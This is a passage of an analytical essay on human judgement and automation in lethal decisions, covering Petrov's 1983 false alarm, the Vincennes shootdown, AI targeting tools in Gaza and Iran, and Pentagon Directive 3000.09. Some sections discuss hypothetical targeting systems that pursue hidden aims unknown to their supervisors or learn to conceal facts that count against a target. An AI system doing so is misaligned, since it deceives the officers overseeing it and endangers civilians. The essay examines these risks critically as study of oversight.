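Officers might have kept quiet about soldiers who would not fight because it reflected badly on them, but they wrote freely about wasteful shooting, which also reflected badly on them. British and Canadian weapons specialists also studied more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers. They reported which guns jammed and which the men liked, and seem to have found no sign of mass non-participation. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a count of who fired, but nobody made such a count. Engen also found a few U.S. Army reports that complained of men not firing, so Marshall may have seen a real problem in some American units.

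Even if Marshall's firing ratio were accurate, it would not show that soldiers were reluctant to kill. Canadian training told men to hold their fire until it would be effective, and a May 1944 memorandum urged them to "wait – wait and again wait". A rifleman who shoots early reveals his position and may be killed. Others did not fire because they were afraid or exhausted, had no target, or had an unspoken truce with the men opposite.

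Marshall's method could not separate these reasons. It also could not show whether the same men held back each time, because he rarely interviewed a company twice. If the same 20 per cent of a company fires in every battle, 20 per cent will have fired after ten battles. If 20 per cent fires each time but chance decides who gets a target, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, will have fired at least once, and there would be no large group of men who cannot kill.

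### What is left of the idea

Marshall returned to the battlefield in Korea and reported that more than half the infantry now fired. Supporters credit the training his book inspired, and McKinnie (2016) describes how Grossman's "killology" later became part of the U.S. military's efforts to prepare soldiers for combat. Jordan accepts the Korean figure but attributes the increase to smaller squads with more automatic weapons. The improvement is uncertain, though, because Marshall's earlier figure and his Korean one were both guesses.

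A made-up example shows how that could work. Suppose a squad of twelve has one automatic weapon, the man carrying it always fires, and 15 per cent of the others do. About 22 per cent of the squad fires. If the squad is cut to nine and given two automatic weapons, the share rises to 34 per cent, though no rifleman has become more willing to kill.

Drill probably does make soldiers shoot faster and with less thought, since that is its purpose. Soldier-Ethicist's *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) defends such training but warns that soldiers who kill by reflex may think about it later and suffer severe guilt if they cannot justify it to themselves. On that account, training postpones the reluctance to kill more than it removes it, and the reluctance comes too late to protect the person who was shot.

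Grossman also argues that killing gets easier with distance. This is plausible, and it matters for anyone who launches a drone at a target beyond the horizon. But other conditions usually change with distance. An artilleryman, for example, also works in a crew, under orders, and cannot see whom he hits. Marshall's machine-gunners, who also worked in crews, supposedly fired at ranges where his riflemen would not. If his observations are reliable, this suggests that working in a crew matters as well as distance.

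Engen finds little support in evolutionary biology, psychology or military history for an inborn resistance to killing. He does not say that everyone can kill. Some soldiers surely hold their fire out of pity or disgust, but nobody knows how many, so we can't say how many more people a machine would kill because it lacks those feelings.

Officers have sometimes been unwilling to believe a machine's warning that an attack was under way, and this kind of reluctance is better documented. In two cases from the 1980s, investigators or the officers themselves have described the decision almost minute by minute.

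### Five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. The screen in front of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, showed the word "launch". A new satellite system had reported a missile leaving the United States, and it soon reported four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov's job was to register such launches and report them to his superiors, and political tensions that year made a Soviet counter-strike a real possibility.

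There were no missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. The satellites were built to detect the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust. To avoid false alarms from sunlit clouds, the designers had them view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, through as much air as possible. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. According to RFE/RL, the software that should have filtered out such reflections failed.

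Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he froze for a few seconds and then began to doubt the alert. It had passed 28 or 29 checks, which seemed suspiciously perfect to him. Operators watching by other means told him they had seen no missiles, but under the protocol they were a support service and he was supposed to rely on the computer. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Twenty-three minutes after his call, nothing had been hit, and he knew he had been right.

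Petrov decided the alarm was false mainly because it showed only five missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, to destroy Soviet forces in one blow.

Bayes' rule shows how much that argument was worth. The odds of an attack, after a new piece of evidence, are the odds before it multiplied by

P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack).

Suppose the siren alone made an attack as likely as not, and that a real first strike would show up as a handful of missiles one time in 50, while a fault would do so half the time. Seeing only a handful then cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 25, and the probability falls from 50 per cent to about 4. If the clouds had instead produced 300 false launches, and the two likelihoods were reversed, the same calculation would have given a 96 per cent probability of attack. Forden likewise concludes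 in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own by mistake.

Petrov was less confident than this arithmetic would justify. He said thirty years later that the odds had been 50-50. Keeping quiet was still sensible, because ground radars would have partly made up for a mistake. They ringed the Soviet Union and could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, which would have left its leaders as much as 15 minutes. The satellites were meant to extend that to about 30. Missing a real attack would therefore have taken away perhaps half the leaders' warning time, while confirming a false one might have helped to start a nuclear war.

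The same fact weakens one of his reasons, because if the operators who saw nothing relied on those radars, they would also have seen nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

People who want humans to keep control of weapons often cite Petrov, as Malvisi (2026) did in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* The case supports them, with qualifications. The alert may have gone automatically to the general staff, so it is unclear whether Petrov's phone call prevented a war or only made it easier for others to dismiss the alarm. Forden thinks the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war on data from a new system. Petrov, who had broken his instructions, thought the outcome depended on who was working that night. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would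 have reported an attack.

### An airliner over the Gulf, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the southern Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft. That day its crew shot down an Iran Air flight. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

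That morning Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and the Vincennes was chasing and shelling them. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus carrying about 290 people took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. Its route took it towards the Vincennes.

A sailor checked the new contact with the ship's identification equipment and got one reading of a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was sending a civilian code. The sailor had to move the equipment's range setting by hand to follow a target, so it was probably still aimed at the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reported that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. The ship broadcast warnings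 on military and civilian distress frequencies, and no one answered.

Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire on the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away, and they agreed, provided he warned it first. When it reached 20 miles, an officer urged him to fire. Rogers held back because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from an attacking fighter.

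By then the aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so his decision gained about two minutes. In the last minute, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, but his console showed it climbing steadily, as it had since take-off. He was soon shouting, and the officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was about nine miles away. Two missiles struck it at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, and killed everyone on board.

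A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined how trained men could misread a rising altitude. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure he is watching an attack may reject whatever doesn't fit. The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian operation over the Fourth of July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the crew knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987. Ships also had standing guidance to label every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

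The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. In his view, Rogers had no other prudent course, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, replied that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby had the same data and interpreted it correctly.

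### Why one officer was right

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes reasoned in much the same way, but Petrov distrusted a machine that was wrong, while the crew distrusted, or never consulted, one that was right.

| | Petrov, 1983 | Rogers, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the instruments showed | Five missile launches, reliability "highest" | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian code |
| What it was | Sunlight on clouds | An airliner |
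| Time | Under five minutes, with no fixed limit | About four minutes, less than one at the end |
| What he expected | A real attack would be massive | Iran might attack that weekend |
| Risk of waiting | Some lost warning time | A missile hitting his ship |

Petrov and Rogers both interpreted the evidence according to what they expected the enemy to do. Petrov's expectation happened to be right. Rogers's was reasonable, but it led him to see every ambiguous sign as part of an attack, including the aircraft's silence, though airline pilots who weren't listening to the distress channel would also have been silent.

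Rogers held his fire while the aircraft came eleven miles closer than he had said he would allow. The delay did not help because nobody used it to check anything. The officer beside him had an altitude readout, which takes a second or two to read. In the American nuclear false alarms that Forden describes, officers did use the time. In November 1979 the displays showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the warning computers. Within minutes officers compared the displays with the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and officers caught the error with the same check.

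A machine would have avoided the misreading aboard the Vincennes, because a program takes altitude directly from the radar rather than from shouted reports, but it might still have shot down the airliner. If its designers had given it the Navy's guidance and the captain's announced plan, it would have assumed the contact was hostile and fired at 20 miles, two minutes earlier than he did. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could.

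### Three sources that agreed

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision made on foot, under more physical strain than officers face on a warship or in a bunker. In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had taken casualties, and he could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

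Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded another and nearly blinded him.

The three reports were probably weaker evidence than they sounded. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching tend to see the enemy in any movement, and the machine-gunners had presumably heard the snipers. If each report had a one in ten chance of being wrong, three independent reports would all be wrong only one time in a thousand, but if all three depended on the same expectation, the chance would stay close to one in ten. Fear and tiredness had not made anyone unwilling to shoot. The American sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who surveyed soldiers in the Second World War, found the same tendency in new replacements. Shooting before they could see a target was a much more common mistake among them than freezing, and Stouffer put it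 down to anxiety.

Ramos nevertheless argues against letting machines make such decisions. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude, but not in close combat among civilians, where a soldier has to judge what a crouching child or a figure at a window is doing. His own story is weak support for this, because human judgement failed in it. He acknowledges this, and says that a system comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. He is also too optimistic about high altitude, given the Iran Air airliner that the Vincennes shot down and the aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003.

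### Building hesitation into a weapon

A programmer can program a weapon to hold fire under uncertainty, but it is hard to decide how long it should wait and for what.

Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *C* the harm of shooting down an innocent one, and *M* the harm if a hostile one strikes first. Suppose that waiting gives a chance *q* of finding out that an innocent contact is innocent, and a chance *h* that a hostile one gets its shot in. If the weapon will fire anyway when nothing new turns up, waiting is better than firing now when

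(1 − *p*)*qC* > *phM*.

For Petrov, *C* was a nuclear war and *h* was small, because the radars would have given a second warning, so waiting was right at almost any *p*. For the Vincennes, *C* is the 290 people aboard the airliner, and *M* can be set at 40 sailors, roughly the number who died on the Stark. If *q* and *h* are both one half, which is a guess, waiting is better unless *p* is above about 88 per cent. A crew convinced that it was facing an F-14 would have been more than 88 per cent sure, and would have fired.

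The formula also counts a passenger and a sailor equally. Crowe thought a captain's first obligation was to his own ship and crew. A navy that agreed with him would multiply *M* by some factor, chosen in peacetime and in writing, before giving the rule to a machine. The weapon was protecting a ship full of people, so Arkin's hope that robots could wait because they need not protect themselves does not help.

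The rule also needs an accurate *p*. A classifier can be 98 per cent sure of an object unlike anything in its training, so a weapon that waits only when its confidence is low will not wait when it is most badly mistaken. Requiring a second kind of evidence is more reliable. The Soviet Union adopted such a requirement after Petrov's alarm, and the following year it apparently began to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both views at once. Designers could similarly require a weapon's camera and radar to agree, but the weapon would then be useless whenever the enemy blinded either one.

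Petrov's best argument is harder to copy. A programmer could write a rule to distrust any attack of fewer than 50 missiles, but only if they had thought of the case in advance, and an enemy who learned of the rule would send 49 to exploit it. A language model has been trained on enough writing about nuclear strategy to produce Petrov's argument without being given it. But its reliability is doubtful, given how much the wording of a prompt changed such models' decisions in the war games.

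An enemy can also create doubt on purpose. Crowe noted that an attacker could fly along an airliner's route and send a civilian code, and the inquiry's papers include a message about an Iranian aircraft imitating American identification signals. If a weapon always held fire for a civilian code, attackers would have a reason to send one. Rogers had to consider this kind of deception too, but he could weigh it against everything else he knew that day, while a weapon following a fixed rule would treat every such aircraft alike until someone rewrote the rule.

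Someone probably would rewrite it, and not always to make it more cautious. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A navy that had lost a ship because its machines did not fire in time would feel the same pressure, and it could lower the firing threshold in every machine overnight.

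A more modest remedy would have helped most aboard the Vincennes. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A program could also sound an alert whenever someone reports a descent while the radar shows a climb, as Ramos wished for with his own contradictory evidence. The captain would still make the decision, but he would have a specific reason to hesitate. This works only if such alerts are rare, because a crew that hears one every few minutes will learn to ignore them.

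## People approving targets chosen by machines: Gaza and Iran

Petrov had to judge one alert and the captain of the Vincennes one aircraft, but an officer who approves targets from a computer-generated list may have to judge dozens in a shift. Israel has used such lists in Gaza, and the United States used software that recommends targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Both countries say that people make the final decision on what to attack, but this offsets the machine's errors only if those people notice them.

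### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, and its Lavender system marks people. The military was already using Gospel in its 2021 operation in Gaza, according to Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, and the Pillar of Fire application passed the recommendations to air and ground forces. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a former intelligence officer who called Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

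Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to them, officers could adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or checking why the machine had picked someone. One source said that checking a target normally took about 20 seconds, enough to confirm he was male. The sources said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were errors. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

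The Israeli military disputes this account. In a response quoted in an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, it acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems help human analysts without replacing them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database becomes a target list if officers treat it as one, and the testimony of six insiders is good evidence of how officers treated it. It is weaker evidence for the numbers, because nobody outside the military can check the 10 per cent error rate or knows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. If officers did spend 20 seconds on each name, one officer could have cleared the list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A check of the target's sex would have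 caught a woman the machine had marked by mistake, but not a man.

### How many errors the approvers must catch

The number of wrong strikes is

*W* = *N* × *e* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of targets, *e* the share that are wrong, and *m* the share of those errors that the approvers miss. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI could produce 100 a day.

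Suppose that 10 per cent of targets are wrong under either method, that approvers catch half the errors, and that the army attacks everything they approve. No army has published a catch rate, so this one is only an illustration. At 50 targets a year, *W* is 50 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5 wrong strikes. At 100 a day, there are 36,500 targets a year, of which 3,650 are wrong, and the approvers let through 1,825. To keep the total at 2.5, they would have to catch 99.93 per cent of the errors while reviewing 730 times as many targets.

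An army could object that the share of wrong strikes has not changed and that it can now make 730 times as many attacks on the enemy. The law also judges proportionality one attack at a time. Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that this is a gap in the law. A single strike that kills ten civilians may be lawful, but 1,000 such strikes in a day would kill 10,000. The formula also leaves out those deaths, because it counts only wrong targets. For example, *W* does not rise if Lavender correctly marks a junior militant and a bomb kills him at home with his children.

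The catch rate can also mislead. An approver who tossed a coin for each target would catch half the errors but also reject half the valid targets, so one in ten of the approved targets would still be wrong. A useful approver has to reject wrong targets at a higher rate than valid ones, which takes either information the machine did not use or time to look harder at the information it did use.

### What experiments show about trust

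Psychologists have found that people can trust a machine too much or too little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants without the computer monitored better, because those with it missed events that it failed to point out. Some of those with it also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted them. Approving a target because a machine wrongly recommended it is an error of this last kind.

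Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants chose to stake a bonus on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested both tendencies in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on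 the difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence and how the aid was described.

If the same curve holds in armies, a short introductory course could make officers worse at judging targets than no course would. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI and did not teach it, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public identifying pictures, with no commander waiting for an answer and no lives at stake.

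A computer may also influence which targets an officer wants to attack. The Cove cites the defence analyst Peter Layton, who argued in 2025 that AI favours what it can count and targets that are easier to hit, and that it encourages "action bias", a preference for acting over waiting. If he is right, even an officer who checks each target carefully may never ask whether the whole list serves the war's purpose.

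### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one target in a thousand had still been wrong after review, American forces would have hit about 13 wrong targets.

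American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources, suggests targets and helps match weapons to them. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the process run faster than people can check its steps. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that work on target lists had gone from taking hours to taking several minutes.

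On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Sources differ on the death toll. Michigan Public (2026) carried an early count of at least 165, Lawfare gave at least 175, Hehir wrote of nearly 200, and the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count is in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), which carries a report from the town by the Spanish news agency EFE. It lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports call the building a girls' school.

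The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. A wall separated it from the base by about 2016, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, according to Air Force Times. But The New York Times (2026) reported from a preliminary inquiry that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officers ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

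### Whether AI was to blame

Many people at first blamed AI for the strike on the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that human analysts had missed the school, according to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a fixed target, probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have done better, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the mistake.

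In September, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. Someone had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

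On this evidence, the school ended up in a war plan because people had recorded the site as a base and failed to correct the record, not because an AI mistook it for one. The software carried their error into the plan quickly. AI shortened the time for checking and gave some staff a reason to think the checking had already been done. This conclusion is provisional, because the officials spoke anonymously and the Pentagon had still not published its report in late November.

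The approvers probably had little chance of catching this error. A lawyer or commander who checked the target against the database would have found it listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, because the recommendation came from the same record. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had made the same kind of circular check. For errors like these, *m* in the formula is close to 1, however many people approve the target.

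The Pentagon has civilian-harm units that map where civilians live and work around a target. According to the Los Angeles Times, cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. None of them reviewed the school. Lawfare blames the institution, whether or not AI played a part.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that American forces recklessly disregarded a known, substantial risk of hitting a civilian building (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If that is right, someone had a specific reason to attack the building that day, and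 the old database entry is only part of the explanation. A senior American official said that the United States does not target civilians.

### The intention gap

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks better data would not solve the problem. In an April 2026 essay in MIT Technology Review's Italian edition, he calls it an illusion that people can step in and control a war fought with AI, because nobody fully understands how these systems work inside (Maoz, 2026). He describes an "intention gap" between what a system is calculating and what its supervisor understands. An approver sees the recommended action but not the aim behind it.

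Suppose an officer asks a system how to make an enemy brigade withdraw from a town, and it recommends destroying a bridge. The screen accurately shows military trucks crossing the bridge, an empty riverbank and a high chance of success, so the officer approves. But the system ranked this bridge above two others because ambulances and food deliveries also use it, and in its training data besieged brigades left sooner when the townspeople were starving. By approving a strike on a bridge that soldiers use, the officer has unknowingly carried out a plan to starve the town.

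The gap could widen if engineers train the system on officers' approvals. It could then learn to leave out facts that count against a target, as Hamilton's fictional drone could have learned to hide the bus. Judging by the war games, asking a language model for its reasons would help only a little.

The published findings do not support the claim in *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, that Minab was close to the scenario he warned about. As far as anyone knows, the software and the officers had the same aim, to hit a Revolutionary Guard facility, and both relied on wrong facts. Even if Maven had displayed its reasoning perfectly, the officers would have read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards.

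The reply's title suggests a better answer to Maoz, which is to test what a system does rather than its inner aims. In the bridge example, engineers could delete the ambulance and food routes from the data and run the request again. If the bridge dropped to third place, they would know that civilian supplies had raised its ranking, without having to understand the network. An officer can also judge a strike's effects without knowing why the machine proposed it, and asking who else used the bridge would have revealed the ambulances. Both methods work only for effects that someone thinks to ask about, so the intention gap remains for harms that nobody has thought of. No public evidence shows that this gap has yet caused a wrongful strike.

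### Can procedures restore real review?

The Cove's article begins with an Australian officer who receives a recommendation from an ally's AI system, with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to advise. No published Australian doctrine explains what the officer should do in that time.

The article proposes five procedures that units could try. In the first, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander repeats each before authorising the strike. The other four are a warning label for doubtful data, a second approver for riskier strikes, a short script of legal questions, and a review after every strike that AI recommended. The script first asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". At Minab, answering that honestly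 would have required someone to look at a recent photograph or search for the school's name.

A second approver helps less than it might seem. If each approver independently catches half the errors, two catch 75 per cent, and it takes eleven to catch 99.93 per cent. If all eleven read the same database entry, they catch no more errors than one would.

Time pressure is the other difficulty. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects fewer errors in a crisis, when decisions are quick and information is incomplete. War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, raises the question of whether putting people into systems that run at machine speed makes those systems work worse. An approver who is always the slowest part of the process will feel pressure to speed up, and going through a checklist can become rote, like the drills that taught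 Patriot crews to launch.

These objections are strong for a moving target, such as a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but much weaker for buildings. The school had stood in the same place for about ten years with a wall around it, so analysts could have checked it before the attacks began. If each of the first day's 1,000 targets needed eight hours of fresh checking, 100 analysts could have finished in ten working days. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would have needed about four years. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement stayed central to targeting in Iran and that officers did not approve strikes in seconds. Even if that is right, spending longer on the same outdated record would not have saved the school.

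Software can do some of the checking too. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. It could catch errors like the one at Minab if it draws on sources outside the targeting database, such as recent satellite images. But staff also now have a better reason than in February to assume that Maven has checked a target, which makes them less likely to check it themselves.

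## Directive 3000.09: the Pentagon's rules against unintended attacks

Maven only recommended targets, and officers still had to approve them. Before an armed force lets a machine attack by itself, it has to decide that the machine is safe enough. Some people expect commanders to be careful about this without outside pressure, because an unpredictable weapon endangers the side that uses it. Michael Horowitz, who had the job of revising the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, holds a version of this view. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he is not very worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

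The Patriot's record partly supports him, since the Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without permission after they shot down two friendly aircraft. But this kind of caution depends on whom a weapon hits by mistake. Suppose a drone makes 20 wrongful attacks in 1,000 flights. Over a front line where both armies' vehicles are mixed together, ten of those attacks might hit its own side. If the army sends the same drone 50 kilometres behind enemy lines, none will, and the 20 victims will be civilians or wounded enemy soldiers. An army that counted only its own losses would restrict the drone at the front and use it freely behind enemy lines, although it is equally unreliable in both places.

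Commanders may also hold back because of the law, their conscience or their orders. For American forces, the main standing order is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

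### What a weapon has to do

The best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the place.

The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Yet in 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That cannot be right, because the directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. A commander can exercise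 judgement beforehand, for example by choosing the box, the two hours and the radar types for the munition in the valley. That may be enough over open sea, but it is much less convincing over a town.

The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. This rule would have stopped the swarm in Just Security's example from following the scattered tanks across 314 square kilometres of farmland, but it would not have saved the soldiers at the captured battery, who were inside the box during the two hours.

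The directive's testing rules come closest to addressing the gap between a weapon's specification and its designers' intent. Weapons must go through verification and validation. Engineers usually take verification to mean checking that a product meets its specification, and validation to mean checking that it does what its users need. The tests must be realistic, include an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, such as ten drones all diving at one barn. Testers must also check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

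The directive sets no numerical standard for a weapon's reliability. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" instead. Human Rights Watch found that phrase six times in the 2023 version and nowhere in the 2012 version, whose procedures were meant to "ensure" robust systems, and it considers the change a weakening. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can ensure that a weapon will never attack the wrong target, but a commander in a hurry can easily decide that a standard without a number has been met.

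Human Rights Watch also criticises the new definition of an unintended engagement. The old one covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Under the new wording, a weapon that hits the right target but cuts off a town's water might no longer count as having failed. The criticism is only partly fair, because the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage.

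### Who approves, and what skips approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, the weapon's safeguards, its test plans or results, and a legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

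Many weapons skip this process, however, as some of the cases described so far show.

| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A munition that searches a box for any enemy radar of three types | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it |
| A drone that can attack only the tank formation an operator selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised battery in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No, because it fires only at equipment, here the incoming missiles, to protect a base with people in it from a fast or massed attack |
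| Software that recommends targets to officers | Probably not, because the directive covers weapon systems |

The exemption for supervised defences makes sense because incoming missiles leave no time for a person to decide. But the Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew was a weapon of this kind. Such weapons must still meet the testing rules, but no senior official outside the normal buying process has to check whether the tests resembled the crowded sky over Kuwait.

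Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". An army is most likely to claim such a need during a war, when it has little time to test new weapons and strong reason to field them.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review process. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. It also quotes an official who declined in 2023 to discuss specific weapons. Perhaps the armed services had proposed no weapon that needed a review, which would fit Horowitz's view. The exemptions may also be so broad that designers could get what they wanted without one. The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

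There is some direct evidence of restraint. Operators reportedly control Anduril's Altius more closely than its design requires. Just Security also describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose software could pursue a selected target after losing its radio link. Operators still flew it by hand until the final dive. The article adds that such limits often reflect what the technology cannot yet do. If so, the restraint will fade as the weapons improve. Horowitz could fairly reply that caution should ease as weapons improve, provided that the improvements include sparing people who are not on the side using them.

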